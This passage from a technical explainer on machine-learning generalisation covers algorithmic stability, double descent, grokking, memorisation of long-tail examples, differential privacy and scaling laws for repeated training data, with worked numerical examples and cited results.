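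Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, turned this into a short proof for full-batch gradient descent. Compare a run on all n examples with a run that leaves out example i. The shared examples never drive the two runs apart, because the loss is convex. Each step therefore adds at most η/n times the loss on example i to the distance. Averaging over i turns that loss into the training loss:

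average distance ≤ (η/n) × (sum of the training losses over the T steps).

If the training loss falls as 1/t, this sum grows only as ln T. Over 500,000 steps it comes to about 14. The sum of the square roots of the losses would be about 1,400, and counting every gradient as having length 1 would give 500,000.

The speed at which the training loss falls depends on the margin. Suppose that some weight vector of length 1 gives every possible example a score of at least m. Weights of length (ln T)/m in the same direction then have a loss below 1/T on every example, and gradient descent does almost as well. The expected test loss is at most of order

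(ln T)²/(m²T) + (ln T)²/(m²n).

For m = ½, η = ½ and 50,000 examples, the bound with the proof's constants limits the generalisation gap to 0.037 after 50,000 full-batch steps and 0.055 after 500,000. The ordinary convex bound rises from 1 to 10 between the same two points.

This result depends on how quickly the loss falls as the score a rises. If the loss falls only as 1/a, the bound on the test loss is of order T^(−1/3) + T^(2/3)/n, ignoring the margin. This bound is smallest when T is of order n and grows afterwards, so early stopping gives a better guarantee than training indefinitely.

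In neural networks, steps on shared examples can push the two runs apart. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, showed that this effect can weaken as the training loss falls. They studied two-layer networks trained with the logistic loss, where only the first layer learns. The strongest downward curvature of the training loss is at most a constant times the training loss divided by the square root of the width, so the problem becomes more nearly convex as training proceeds and the loss shrinks. If a linear approximation to the network at the start of training can separate the data with margin m, the gap is again of order (ln T)²/(m²n).

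The width they require grows only as (ln T)⁴, whereas an earlier stability result required it to grow as T². The constants are large, though. With inputs of length 1, softplus (a smooth activation), initial outputs of at most 1, m = ½ and 50,000 steps, the theorem requires about 110 million hidden units. It also excludes the most common kind of unit, which sets negative inputs to zero, because that function has a kink.

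Noisy labels weaken the argument. Until the network starts to fit the noise, the training loss stays near the noise level, so each step adds about as much to the stability bound as the last. In *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) proved that the test loss of a two-layer network can still approach the noise level in regression, but their proof requires fewer than order n training steps and a width of order (ηT)⁵.

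### Test loss can rise while accuracy improves

A model can often separate its training set and still misclassify some new examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how gradient descent behaves in this case in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. No finite weights minimise the logistic loss on separable data, because scaling up weights that separate the data always lowers it. The weights therefore keep growing, in proportion to ln t, where t is the number of training steps.

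The direction of the weights also changes. An example with score a has a gradient of roughly e^(−a) times its input, so the examples with the lowest scores soon supply nearly all of the gradient. Gradient descent keeps raising those scores, and the direction of the weights approaches the one with the largest possible margin. The training loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks only as 1/ln t, so the margin can still be improving long after the training loss is negligible.

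A small example shows how this can reduce classification error while the test loss rises. Multiply each input by its label, +1 or −1, so that a positive score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ means a correct prediction. The training examples are (1, 0) and (0, ½). Of ten test examples, four equal the first training example and four equal the second. The ninth is (−1, 0), which is the first training example with the wrong label, and the tenth is (−1, 0.7). Starting from zero weights and taking tiny steps, gradient descent gives these results:

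| Sum of step sizes | Training loss | Margin | Test loss | Test errors out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.219 | 0.327 | 0.52 | 2 |
| 60 | 0.088 | 0.376 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.027 | 0.404 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0.003 | 0.424 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.0003 | 0.431 | 0.94 | 1 |

The weights approach the direction (1, 2), which has a margin of 0.447. The model classifies the tenth example correctly once w₂ is more than about 1.43 times w₁, which happens when the step sizes add up to about 300. By then the test loss is already rising, because the model gets the mislabelled example wrong with increasing confidence. The mislabelled example contributes 98% of the final test loss.

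Soudry and colleagues found the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Most of the improvement came before the network had fitted every training label. At epoch 400, validation error had already fallen to 9.1%, while training error was still 0.07%.

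The advice not to use validation loss to decide when to stop training makes sense if only the predicted class matters. But the model's growing overconfidence is a problem for anyone who uses its probabilities.

### When is fitting noise harmless?

In regression, a model that fits every noisy label exactly reproduces the noise at the training points. It can still predict well on new examples if the noise has little effect on its predictions there.

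Suppose a linear model is trained on n = 1,000 examples, each with one useful feature of variance 1 and p = 100,000 useless features of variance 0.0001. The features are independent, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits every label. Each training example has a nearly unique combination of useless features, which the model can use to fit that example's noise with little effect on its predictions for new examples. The noise adds about nσ²/(p − n) to the expected squared error on a new example, which is about 1% of σ². The useless features also shrink the useful weight by about 1%, as a small ridge penalty would.

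Researchers distinguish three kinds of overfitting by how the test error of a model that fits noisy data exactly changes as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the lowest possible value, which happens here if p grows faster than n and the useless features have small enough variance. It is tempered if the test error settles at a higher value, as it does when p = 10n, where the noise adds about σ²/9 however large n gets. It is catastrophic if the test error grows without limit, as it can when p is very close to n.

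Nearest-neighbour classification is a tempered case. If a random 10% of all labels in a two-class problem are wrong, the best possible classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. The nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with about 18%, because the label it copies may also be wrong. The networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on partly random labels also look more tempered than benign, since their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

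Benign overfitting requires a model to be biased towards the useful features but still able to use others. Wilson illustrates this with a 150th-order polynomial and a penalty that is larger for higher-order terms. The polynomial describes simple data with its low-order terms, but it can also fit pure noise exactly.

### Why can more data make a model worse?

If every feature has the same variance and the signal is spread evenly over them, the model has no such preference. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, studied this case with d = 1,000 Gaussian features, a true weight vector of length 1 and label noise with standard deviation 0.1. Gradient descent runs to convergence. For large d, the expected excess test error is approximately

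(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) when n is below d, and

σ²d/(n − d) when n is above d.

The first term comes from the part of the true weights that the data do not determine, and it shrinks as n grows. The other terms come from the noise and the model's sensitivity to it, and they become infinite at n = d. The last column of the table below uses the best ridge penalty, which for this problem adds 10‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors at every n.

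| Examples n | Excess test error, no penalty | Excess test error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Without a penalty, increasing the dataset from 900 to 990 examples makes the excess error five times as large. This contradicts the dilution claim as well as the belief that more data always helps. Below 1,000 examples the training loss is zero, so the generalisation gap equals the test loss and grows with it.

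The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, illustrates the cause with a two-dimensional example. The true weights are (1, 1). The first input is (−1, 3), and noise raises its label from 2 to 3. The second input is (0, 1), and noise lowers its label from 1 to 0. The shortest weight vector that fits the first example alone is (−0.3, 0.9), at a squared distance of 1.7 from the true weights. The only weight vector that fits both examples is (−3, 0), at a squared distance of 17.

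The same thing happens in 1,000 dimensions. When the number of examples n is just below the dimension d, most of a new input lies within the span of the earlier ones. The model can fit the noise in the new label only through the small part of the input outside that span, which takes large weights. It doesn't need large weights when n is far below d, because many weight vectors fit the data and gradient descent finds one with a small norm. If n is far above d, no weight vector fits the data exactly, and the noise averages out.

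Near n = d, the training loss is almost flat in some direction that matters for new examples. The strongly convex stability bound, 2L²/(γn), does not shrink there because the curvature γ falls faster than n grows. A ridge penalty removes the peak in test error by keeping the curvature above a fixed minimum. Early stopping has a similar effect because gradient descent learns the flattest directions last.

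In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that more data can also increase test error in neural networks. They trained transformers to translate German into English, keeping T fixed at 80,000 steps. For some model sizes, test loss was higher with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000. For some sizes of five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, four times as much data did not reduce test error. For most models, however, more data did reduce the error.

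Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error tends to peak near the interpolation threshold, where this number equals n, the number of training examples. More data moves the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was past it can end up at the peak. The hypothesis is informal, since they count an error of up to 10% as almost perfect and have no rule for how wide the critical region around the threshold should be.

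Common training practices such as early stopping often prevent double descent. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that Nakkiran and colleagues could not reproduce the harm from extra data at any model size once they used early stopping. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that such practices may explain why studies of how language models improve with scale generally show no double descent. Mild regularisation can also help, but if it is too weak, test error can still peak. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a derivation in which a peak remains under a small ridge penalty. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reviews earlier work in which test error can peak twice as the dataset grows, once because of label noise and once because of the network's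 nonlinearity.

### A second descent during training

Nakkiran and colleagues also saw test error rise and fall within a single training run. They trained ResNet18-type image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the training labels wrong. In wide networks, test error fell, rose as the network came close to fitting every label, and then fell again. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the labels by the end of training, test error fell and then rose. In the smallest networks, it fell throughout. With 10% of the labels wrong, test error at the end of training could be below its first minimum, in which case stopping at the first rise would have left the error higher.

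The explanation for dataset size does not easily extend to training time. Rohin Shah objected in the newsletter that any preference for simple solutions acts throughout training, so it is unclear why that preference should help only after the network has fitted the noise.

One reason is that training learns different directions at different speeds. Consider an extension of the mean-estimation problem with a hundred fast directions and one slow one. The fast directions together contribute 1 to the initial excess error, and the slow one also contributes 1. Noise adds 0.01 to the excess error for each direction that training has fitted completely. Each step closes 10% of the remaining distance in the fast directions and 0.1% in the slow one.

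The excess error starts at 2 and falls to 1.49 after 7 steps. It then rises to 1.90 after about 45 steps, as the model fits noise in the fast directions. The error falls again, to 1.01 after 3,000 steps, because the model learns the signal in the slow direction, although it never removes the noise it has already fitted.

Recent experiments suggest that epoch-wise double descent depends heavily on the data. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) repeated an epoch-wise double descent experiment without label noise, and the second descent disappeared. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports a second descent for 7 million simulated collisions with very unequal class sizes, but not for a balanced set of 800,000. Unequal classes might explain this difference by making some features slower to learn, but the two datasets also differ in size.

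### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, performs badly on test data for a long time, and then improves sharply on the test data. Power and others described this in 2022 and called it grokking. Grokking counts against the claim that generalisation error rises with training time, because the generalisation gap narrows during repeated passes over the same data.

A standard task is modular addition, where the network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number. If that number is 97, there are only 9,409 pairs (a, b). The network trains on some of them and is tested on others. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight strengths of weight decay, all with a step size of 0.001.

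| Weight decay μ | Runs that grokked | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 or 0.01 | none | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 |
| 5.0 | none | – |

At μ = 0.1, the networks had fitted their training data after roughly 600 steps, so more than 95% of the time to grokking came afterwards. Stronger decay shortened this delay, up to the point where it began to interfere with learning. Networks with μ at or below 0.01 failed to grok, possibly because the runs ended too soon. If the delay is inversely proportional to μ, grokking at 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps.

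Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved a linear model that explains this dependence. When there are fewer examples than weights, the weights can move in some directions without changing any training prediction. The training loss has zero gradient in these directions, so it leaves the initial weights' components there unchanged, and these cause errors on new examples. Only weight decay shrinks them, multiplying them by 1 − ημ at each step. The delay is therefore of order 1/(ημ), or 10,000 steps for a learning rate η = 0.001 and weight decay μ = 0.1. Momentum θ multiplies the delay by 1 − θ. Kim found that delays in modular addition followed the predicted scaling.

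In nonlinear networks, weight decay may also change which features the network uses. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes a network that first fits the data with features close to its random initial ones. Weight decay prevents an exact fit, and the small training error that remains slowly drives the network to learn features suited to the task. Experiments on an 84 by 90 grid of step sizes and weight decays gave the same inverse dependence on ημ. They also confirmed that too much decay prevents the network from generalising or even fitting the data.

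Delayed generalisation does not require weight decay, however. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which the delay persists without it. In that model, regularisation changes how long the delay lasts and determines whether the model can reach a given test error. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Networks still grokked modular addition, but the length of the weight vector increased as they generalised, so shrinking weights cannot explain grokking in general.

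## Does memorising single examples always hurt?

A single training example can be the only evidence a model has about a rare kind of case. If a training set contains one photograph of a certain bird species, a model that ignores it may get every later photograph of that species wrong. The overfitting argument depends on whatever a model learns from only one example being an accident of the sample, which is true of only some of it.

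### A score for each example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation score of a training example as

P(correct label when the example is in the training set) − P(correct label when it is left out).

Both probabilities are over the random choices made in training. A score near 1 means the model gets this label right only because it trained on this example. A score near 0 usually means the model can learn to predict the label from the other examples. The score concerns only labels, so a high score does not mean the model could reproduce the image, as diffusion models sometimes do.

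Averaged over examples and random datasets, the memorisation score equals the generalisation gap in accuracy, apart from the tiny difference between training on n and on n − 1 examples. (The result has the opposite sign in Feldman's lemma.) This is the replace-one identity, except that an example is removed instead of swapped, so the score measures instability for each example.

The Inception network that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly and reached 85.8% test accuracy must have had an average score of about 0.14. It could be that 14% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0, or that every image scored 0.14.

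### Why ignoring lone examples can be costly

Feldman models the data as a mixture of many subgroups, such as bird species or unusual camera angles. All members of a subgroup share a label, and the labels of other subgroups do not help predict it. The learner may know how many rare subgroups to expect, but not how common any particular one is.

Suppose there are two possible labels and 1,000 training examples. Half of the data come from 500 uncommon subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 very rare subgroups, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, 184 uncommon subgroups and about 500 very rare ones appear exactly once in the training set. Feldman calls an example that is the only one from its subgroup a singleton.

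| Learner | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises every label | 0 | 34.2% | 34.2 points |
| Guesses on subgroups seen only once | 34.2% | 43.4% | 9.2 points |

Memorising the singletons makes the gap almost four times as large, yet it lowers the test error by 9.2 percentage points. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the 184 uncommon subgroups. Memorising the 500 very rare ones lowers the test error by only 0.025 points. A learner could skip the very rare subgroups with little loss if it could identify them, but subgroups of both kinds have appeared once, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them.

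The general theorem puts a price on each singleton that a learner gets wrong. If a is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup, the price is

p₁ = E[a²(1 − a)^(n−1)] / E[a(1 − a)^(n−1)],

which is the expected frequency of a subgroup given that it has appeared once. The expected test error exceeds the lowest achievable by at least p₁ times the expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong. In the example p₁ is 0.00027, and guessing gets about 342 singletons wrong, which gives the 9.2 points.

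Uniform stability therefore increases test error here. If an algorithm has ε = 0.1 for classification error, no memorisation score can exceed 0.1, so it can label singletons correctly at most 60% of the time. Its test error is then at least 7.4 percentage points above the minimum, however small its generalisation gap.

This result depends on the frequencies. If the 500 uncommon subgroups are replaced by 50 common ones, each with a frequency of 1 in 100, the training set still contains about 500 singletons. But almost all of them come from very rare subgroups, and guessing on them raises the error by less than 0.04 points. For memorisation to help much, a substantial share of the data must come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, which are rare enough to appear once in training but common enough to affect the test error.

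Zipf's distribution, in which the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i, meets this condition. Feldman calculates that with 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, singletons make up about 17% of the training set. A learner that does no better than chance on them has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum of about 15%.

The argument also assumes that learning one example's label affects predictions on the rest of its subgroup. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so a learner could change its answers only on the training images without affecting its test error. Nearest-neighbour classification satisfies the assumption when subgroups are well separated, and Feldman proves it for some linear classifiers in high dimensions. The assumption is plausible for neural networks, but he does not prove it for them.

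### Removing the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Measuring scores by leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Instead, they trained 4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 (50,000 training images in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet, each on a random 70% of its dataset. For each image, they compared the accuracy of the networks that had trained on it with that of the networks that had not.

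About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than random ones, even though they included outliers and wrong labels. On MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, memorisation mattered much less.

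If the long-tail theory is right, many memorised examples should each help with a few similar test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Share of test images affected | Affected test images that depend on one training image |
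|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 0.33% | 31 of 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 8.88% | 774 of 888 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 2.92% | 1,298 of 1,462 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the dataset. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

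Some of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. Training images that raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points were almost always near-duplicates of it or photographs from the same series, especially in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had a smaller effect, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

The scores also describe networks trained on 70% of the data. An image is more likely to be the only one of its kind in a smaller dataset, so scores on the full dataset are probably somewhat lower. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks also produced somewhat different pairs (1,095 and 1,062, with about 82% in common). A shortcut that retrained only the last layer was 720 times faster but found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers.

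Removing images shows that they contain useful information, but not that a network must memorise their labels to use it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to testing this by keeping all the data and adding a regulariser that stops memorisation. On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images, a vision transformer trained with the regulariser failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved. The long-tail theory predicts this pattern, although such a strong regulariser may also hinder small classes in other ways.

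### Wrong labels

Networks memorise mislabelled examples as well as unusual ones, but this is not necessarily overfitting. In Feldman's model, a learner should memorise a singleton's label if that label is more likely to be right than any other. Suppose there are ten classes and a random label replaces the true one 60% of the time. The observed label is then correct with probability 46%, while a random guess is correct with probability 10%. Memorising is therefore the best strategy on average, even though most of the memorised labels were assigned at random.

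If a hundred similar images are labelled "dog" and one is labelled "cat", the "cat" label is evidently a mistake. Memorising it gains nothing and may worsen predictions on similar images, as it does in nearest-neighbour classification. Memorisation scores can be near 1 whether memorising helps or hurts, because they measure only an example's effect on the prediction of its own label. The effect on held-out examples distinguishes the two cases, so the pairs found by Feldman and Zhang are better evidence than the scores alone.

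*SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, says that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subgroups. *APEX* (2026) cites experiments in which the two kinds show different learning dynamics, and notes that more data can resolve the uncertainty about a valid but unusual example, while label noise remains. Both positions can be right, because the learner in Feldman's model receives only the number of times each subgroup has appeared, while a real network also receives the content of the images. Even an imperfect way to distinguish the two kinds would reduce the useless memorisation that the theory requires.

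The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. It also says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, describe a setting where the benefit and harm of memorisation are easy to separate. Each example combines a few features, some of which occur only once in the training set, and a linear model fits the data with the shortest possible weight vector. If the labels have no noise, the model predicts well on test examples that combine t of these once-seen features, even though the combination never occurred in training. With label noise of variance σ², the bound on the squared error is about tσ², because the weights learned for each memorised feature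 include the noise from its single training example.

They found a similar benefit in neural networks that add up the values of several handwritten characters. Some characters appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each character separately could handle new combinations of two such characters if they had memorised the training data. Networks with strong weight decay did not memorise it and did much worse. Networks that processed all the characters as a single image also did much worse, so memorisation helps here only if the architecture can combine what it has memorised.

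### Storing details that do not matter

Memorising a label takes only a few bits, but Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that an accurate learner must sometimes store almost everything about an example, including details irrelevant to the task.

In one of their problems, every example is a string of d bits and the label is the subgroup it came from. Each subgroup fixes a small set of the bits, and the rest are random. Suppose d is 1,000, each subgroup fixes 150 bits, and the learner has one example from each of 10,000 subgroups. A new example agrees with the stored example from its own subgroup on about 575 bits, and with any other stored example on about 500. If the learner chooses the closest match, it is right about 80% of the time. It can't discard the 850 irrelevant bits, because one example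 does not show which they are. If it keeps a random half of the bits, it is right only about 30% of the time, because an example from another subgroup often matches better by chance.

Brown and colleagues showed that, for some problems, any learner whose error is close to the minimum must store on the order of nd bits about its training set, a constant fraction of all the information in it. These bits are specific to the sample, because the count excludes information about the true distribution. In experiments on artificial data of this kind, an attacker who could only query the trained models recovered on average more than 97% of the bits of the singletons.

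The proofs assume that subgroups are independent, which is a considerable simplification for language or images. Brown and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without this assumption, as long as useful and irrelevant details are mixed together and the learner can't tell them apart.

The result also depends on many subgroups having only one example each. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) worked out how the requirement changes when the learner has k examples from the same cluster and must decide whether a new point belongs to that cluster or to the background.

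| Type of cluster | Bits about the sample that an accurate learner must store, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | d/k |
| Binary, with every coordinate slightly biased | d/k for k up to about √d, then almost none |
| Binary, with a few fixed bits (as in Brown and colleagues) | d/4ᵏ |

For d = 10,000, five examples reduce the memorisation requirement from the order of 10,000 bits to about 2,000 for a Gaussian cluster and about 10 for a cluster with fixed bits. The requirement falls further with fixed bits because the irrelevant bits vary between examples, so a learner can quickly identify them. This is a form of the dilution claim, but the effect depends on the number of similar examples rather than the size of the whole dataset. If a larger dataset also adds new rare subgroups, a learner may still need to memorise many examples.

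### The price of privacy

Differential privacy enforces stability directly, usually to protect the people whose data a model trained on. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any set of possible outcomes, a private algorithm satisfies

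P(outcome from S) ≤ eᵇ × P(outcome from S′) + δ,

where δ is tiny. The privacy budget b, usually written ε in this literature, is smaller for stronger privacy. The most common method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, so that no single example has much visible effect.

Differential privacy limits memorisation. If an example has one of ten equally likely labels and the other examples give no clue which, Feldman shows that a private model can fit the label with probability at most eᵇ/10 + δ. This is about 27% for b = 1 and 60% for b = 1.8. For b = 8, a common choice in experiments, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no guarantee, although the noise may still prevent much memorisation in practice.

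The table below gives recent results on CIFAR-10 and on EyePACS, which has 35,126 retinal photographs for training. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) and *DP-MicroAdam* (2025), and the EyePACS figures come from Mokhtari and colleagues. The EyePACS figures are AUC scores, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Public data used first | b = 1 | b = 8 | No privacy |
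|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | none | 56.4% | – | over 95% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet | – | 93.8% | 97.2% |
| EyePACS, AUC | none | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.3 |
| EyePACS, AUC | ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

*DP-MicroAdam* reports that the best private accuracy on ImageNet at b = 8 is 39.2%. The unregularised Inception network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained in 2016 reached 59.8% without privacy.

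A newer method in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* reaches 82.96% on CIFAR-10 at b = 1, but it protects only the images, not their labels. Feldman's limit on fitting labels does not apply to it, so its result is not directly comparable with 56.4%.

Reduced memorisation explains only part of these losses. Clipping and noise also make common patterns harder to learn, and better methods can recover some of the lost accuracy. Pretraining on public data helps because the network no longer has to learn everything from the private examples. Mokhtari and colleagues found that their non-private models overfitted and needed early stopping, while the private ones did not overfit within 20 epochs. Stability prevented the rise in test error, as the theory would suggest, but the private models still performed worse.

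Limiting memorisation also raises error unevenly. Feldman calculated the increase for ten classes and Zipf frequencies, with no example's memorisation score allowed above 0.5, which corresponds to a differential privacy budget of about 1.8.

| Subgroups | Examples | Lowest possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
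| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If the first two rows describe two populations in one dataset, the smaller population loses more than twice as much accuracy for the same privacy, because it has fewer examples of each subgroup. Feldman suggests that giving the smaller population a larger privacy budget could balance the accuracy losses, but its members would then have weaker privacy.

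## How many times can a language model reuse the same data?

Until recently, developers of large language models mostly avoided overfitting by training on each piece of text only once. This is becoming harder because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, quadruples each year, while text on the web grows by 3%.

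Training takes roughly 6dD arithmetic operations, where d is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. If computation grows fourfold each year and developers split the increase evenly between larger models and more tokens, the number of tokens doubles each year. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* cites a projection that public text could run out as early as 2028. Text is already scarce in some languages. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, note that filtering a large web collection leaves only around 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

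### Counting repeats as less data

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula from 2022 that predicts the test loss of a language model:

test loss = E + A/d^α + B/D^β.

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little data. The other letters are constants fitted to training runs. The law assumes that every token is new. For K epochs on n unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with an effective amount of data,

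n × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(K−1)/R))],

and found that R was about 15. Four epochs then count as 3.7 epochs of fresh data and sixteen as 10.5, and no number of epochs can count as more than 16. The formula describes moderate repetition well. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion.

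However, the formula assumes that every extra epoch adds to the effective data, so the loss it predicts can never rise. In the experiments, the actual loss did rise after enough epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does "not model the possibility" that extra epochs do harm, and Kim and colleagues point out that the fit left out most of the runs that overfitted.

### A penalty for repetition

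Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treated the harm as a separate cost. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. (The largest models and datasets appear only in single-epoch runs. The repeated runs stop at 500 million parameters and 800 million tokens.) They first fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict the loss of the other runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The difference between the actual and predicted loss is the cost of repetition. Their simplest formula for it is

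penalty = P × (K − 1) × d/n,

where P is a fitted constant, about 0.023 in the main experiments. The penalty is zero for a single epoch. It grows with each extra epoch and with the number of parameters per unique token. This formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula refitted to the same runs.

A fuller version with four constants explained 99%. In this version the penalty is proportional to

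(K − 1)^1.68 × d^1.35 / n^0.85.

Doubling the number of extra epochs therefore makes the penalty about 3.2 times as large. The table shows the loss calculated from the fitted constants for a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens.

| Epochs | Loss if repeats were fresh | Penalty | Predicted loss | Effective-data prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
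| 2 | 3.54 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for up to four epochs. After about eight epochs, the penalty grows faster than the benefit of further training, so the loss starts to rise.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested the same ratio, (K − 1)d/n, on models of 23 to 361 million parameters with a different optimiser and no weight decay. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the penalty from repetition. But the penalty grew only as the ratio to the power 1.07, so it was almost proportional to the number of extra epochs. Lovelace and colleagues fitted their fuller formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs and found an exponent of 1.04 on extra epochs. The ratio is well supported, but the steep growth with epochs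 may be specific to one training setup.

### Larger models or more epochs?

A formula that fits old runs may still predict new ones poorly. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the unique data and the amount of computation, used each formula to predict the best model size, and trained a model of each predicted size. The results below use perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

| Unique tokens | Operations | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
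|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 25.3 |
| | | Effective data | 500 million | 7 | 23.9 |
| | | Penalty | 700 million | 5 | 22.9 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| | | Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| | | Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The penalty formula also gave a slightly better model in a third comparison, with 500 million tokens and half as much computation. The model chosen by the Chinchilla formula reached a perplexity of 19.0 there, so doubling the computation and still following that formula made the model worse.

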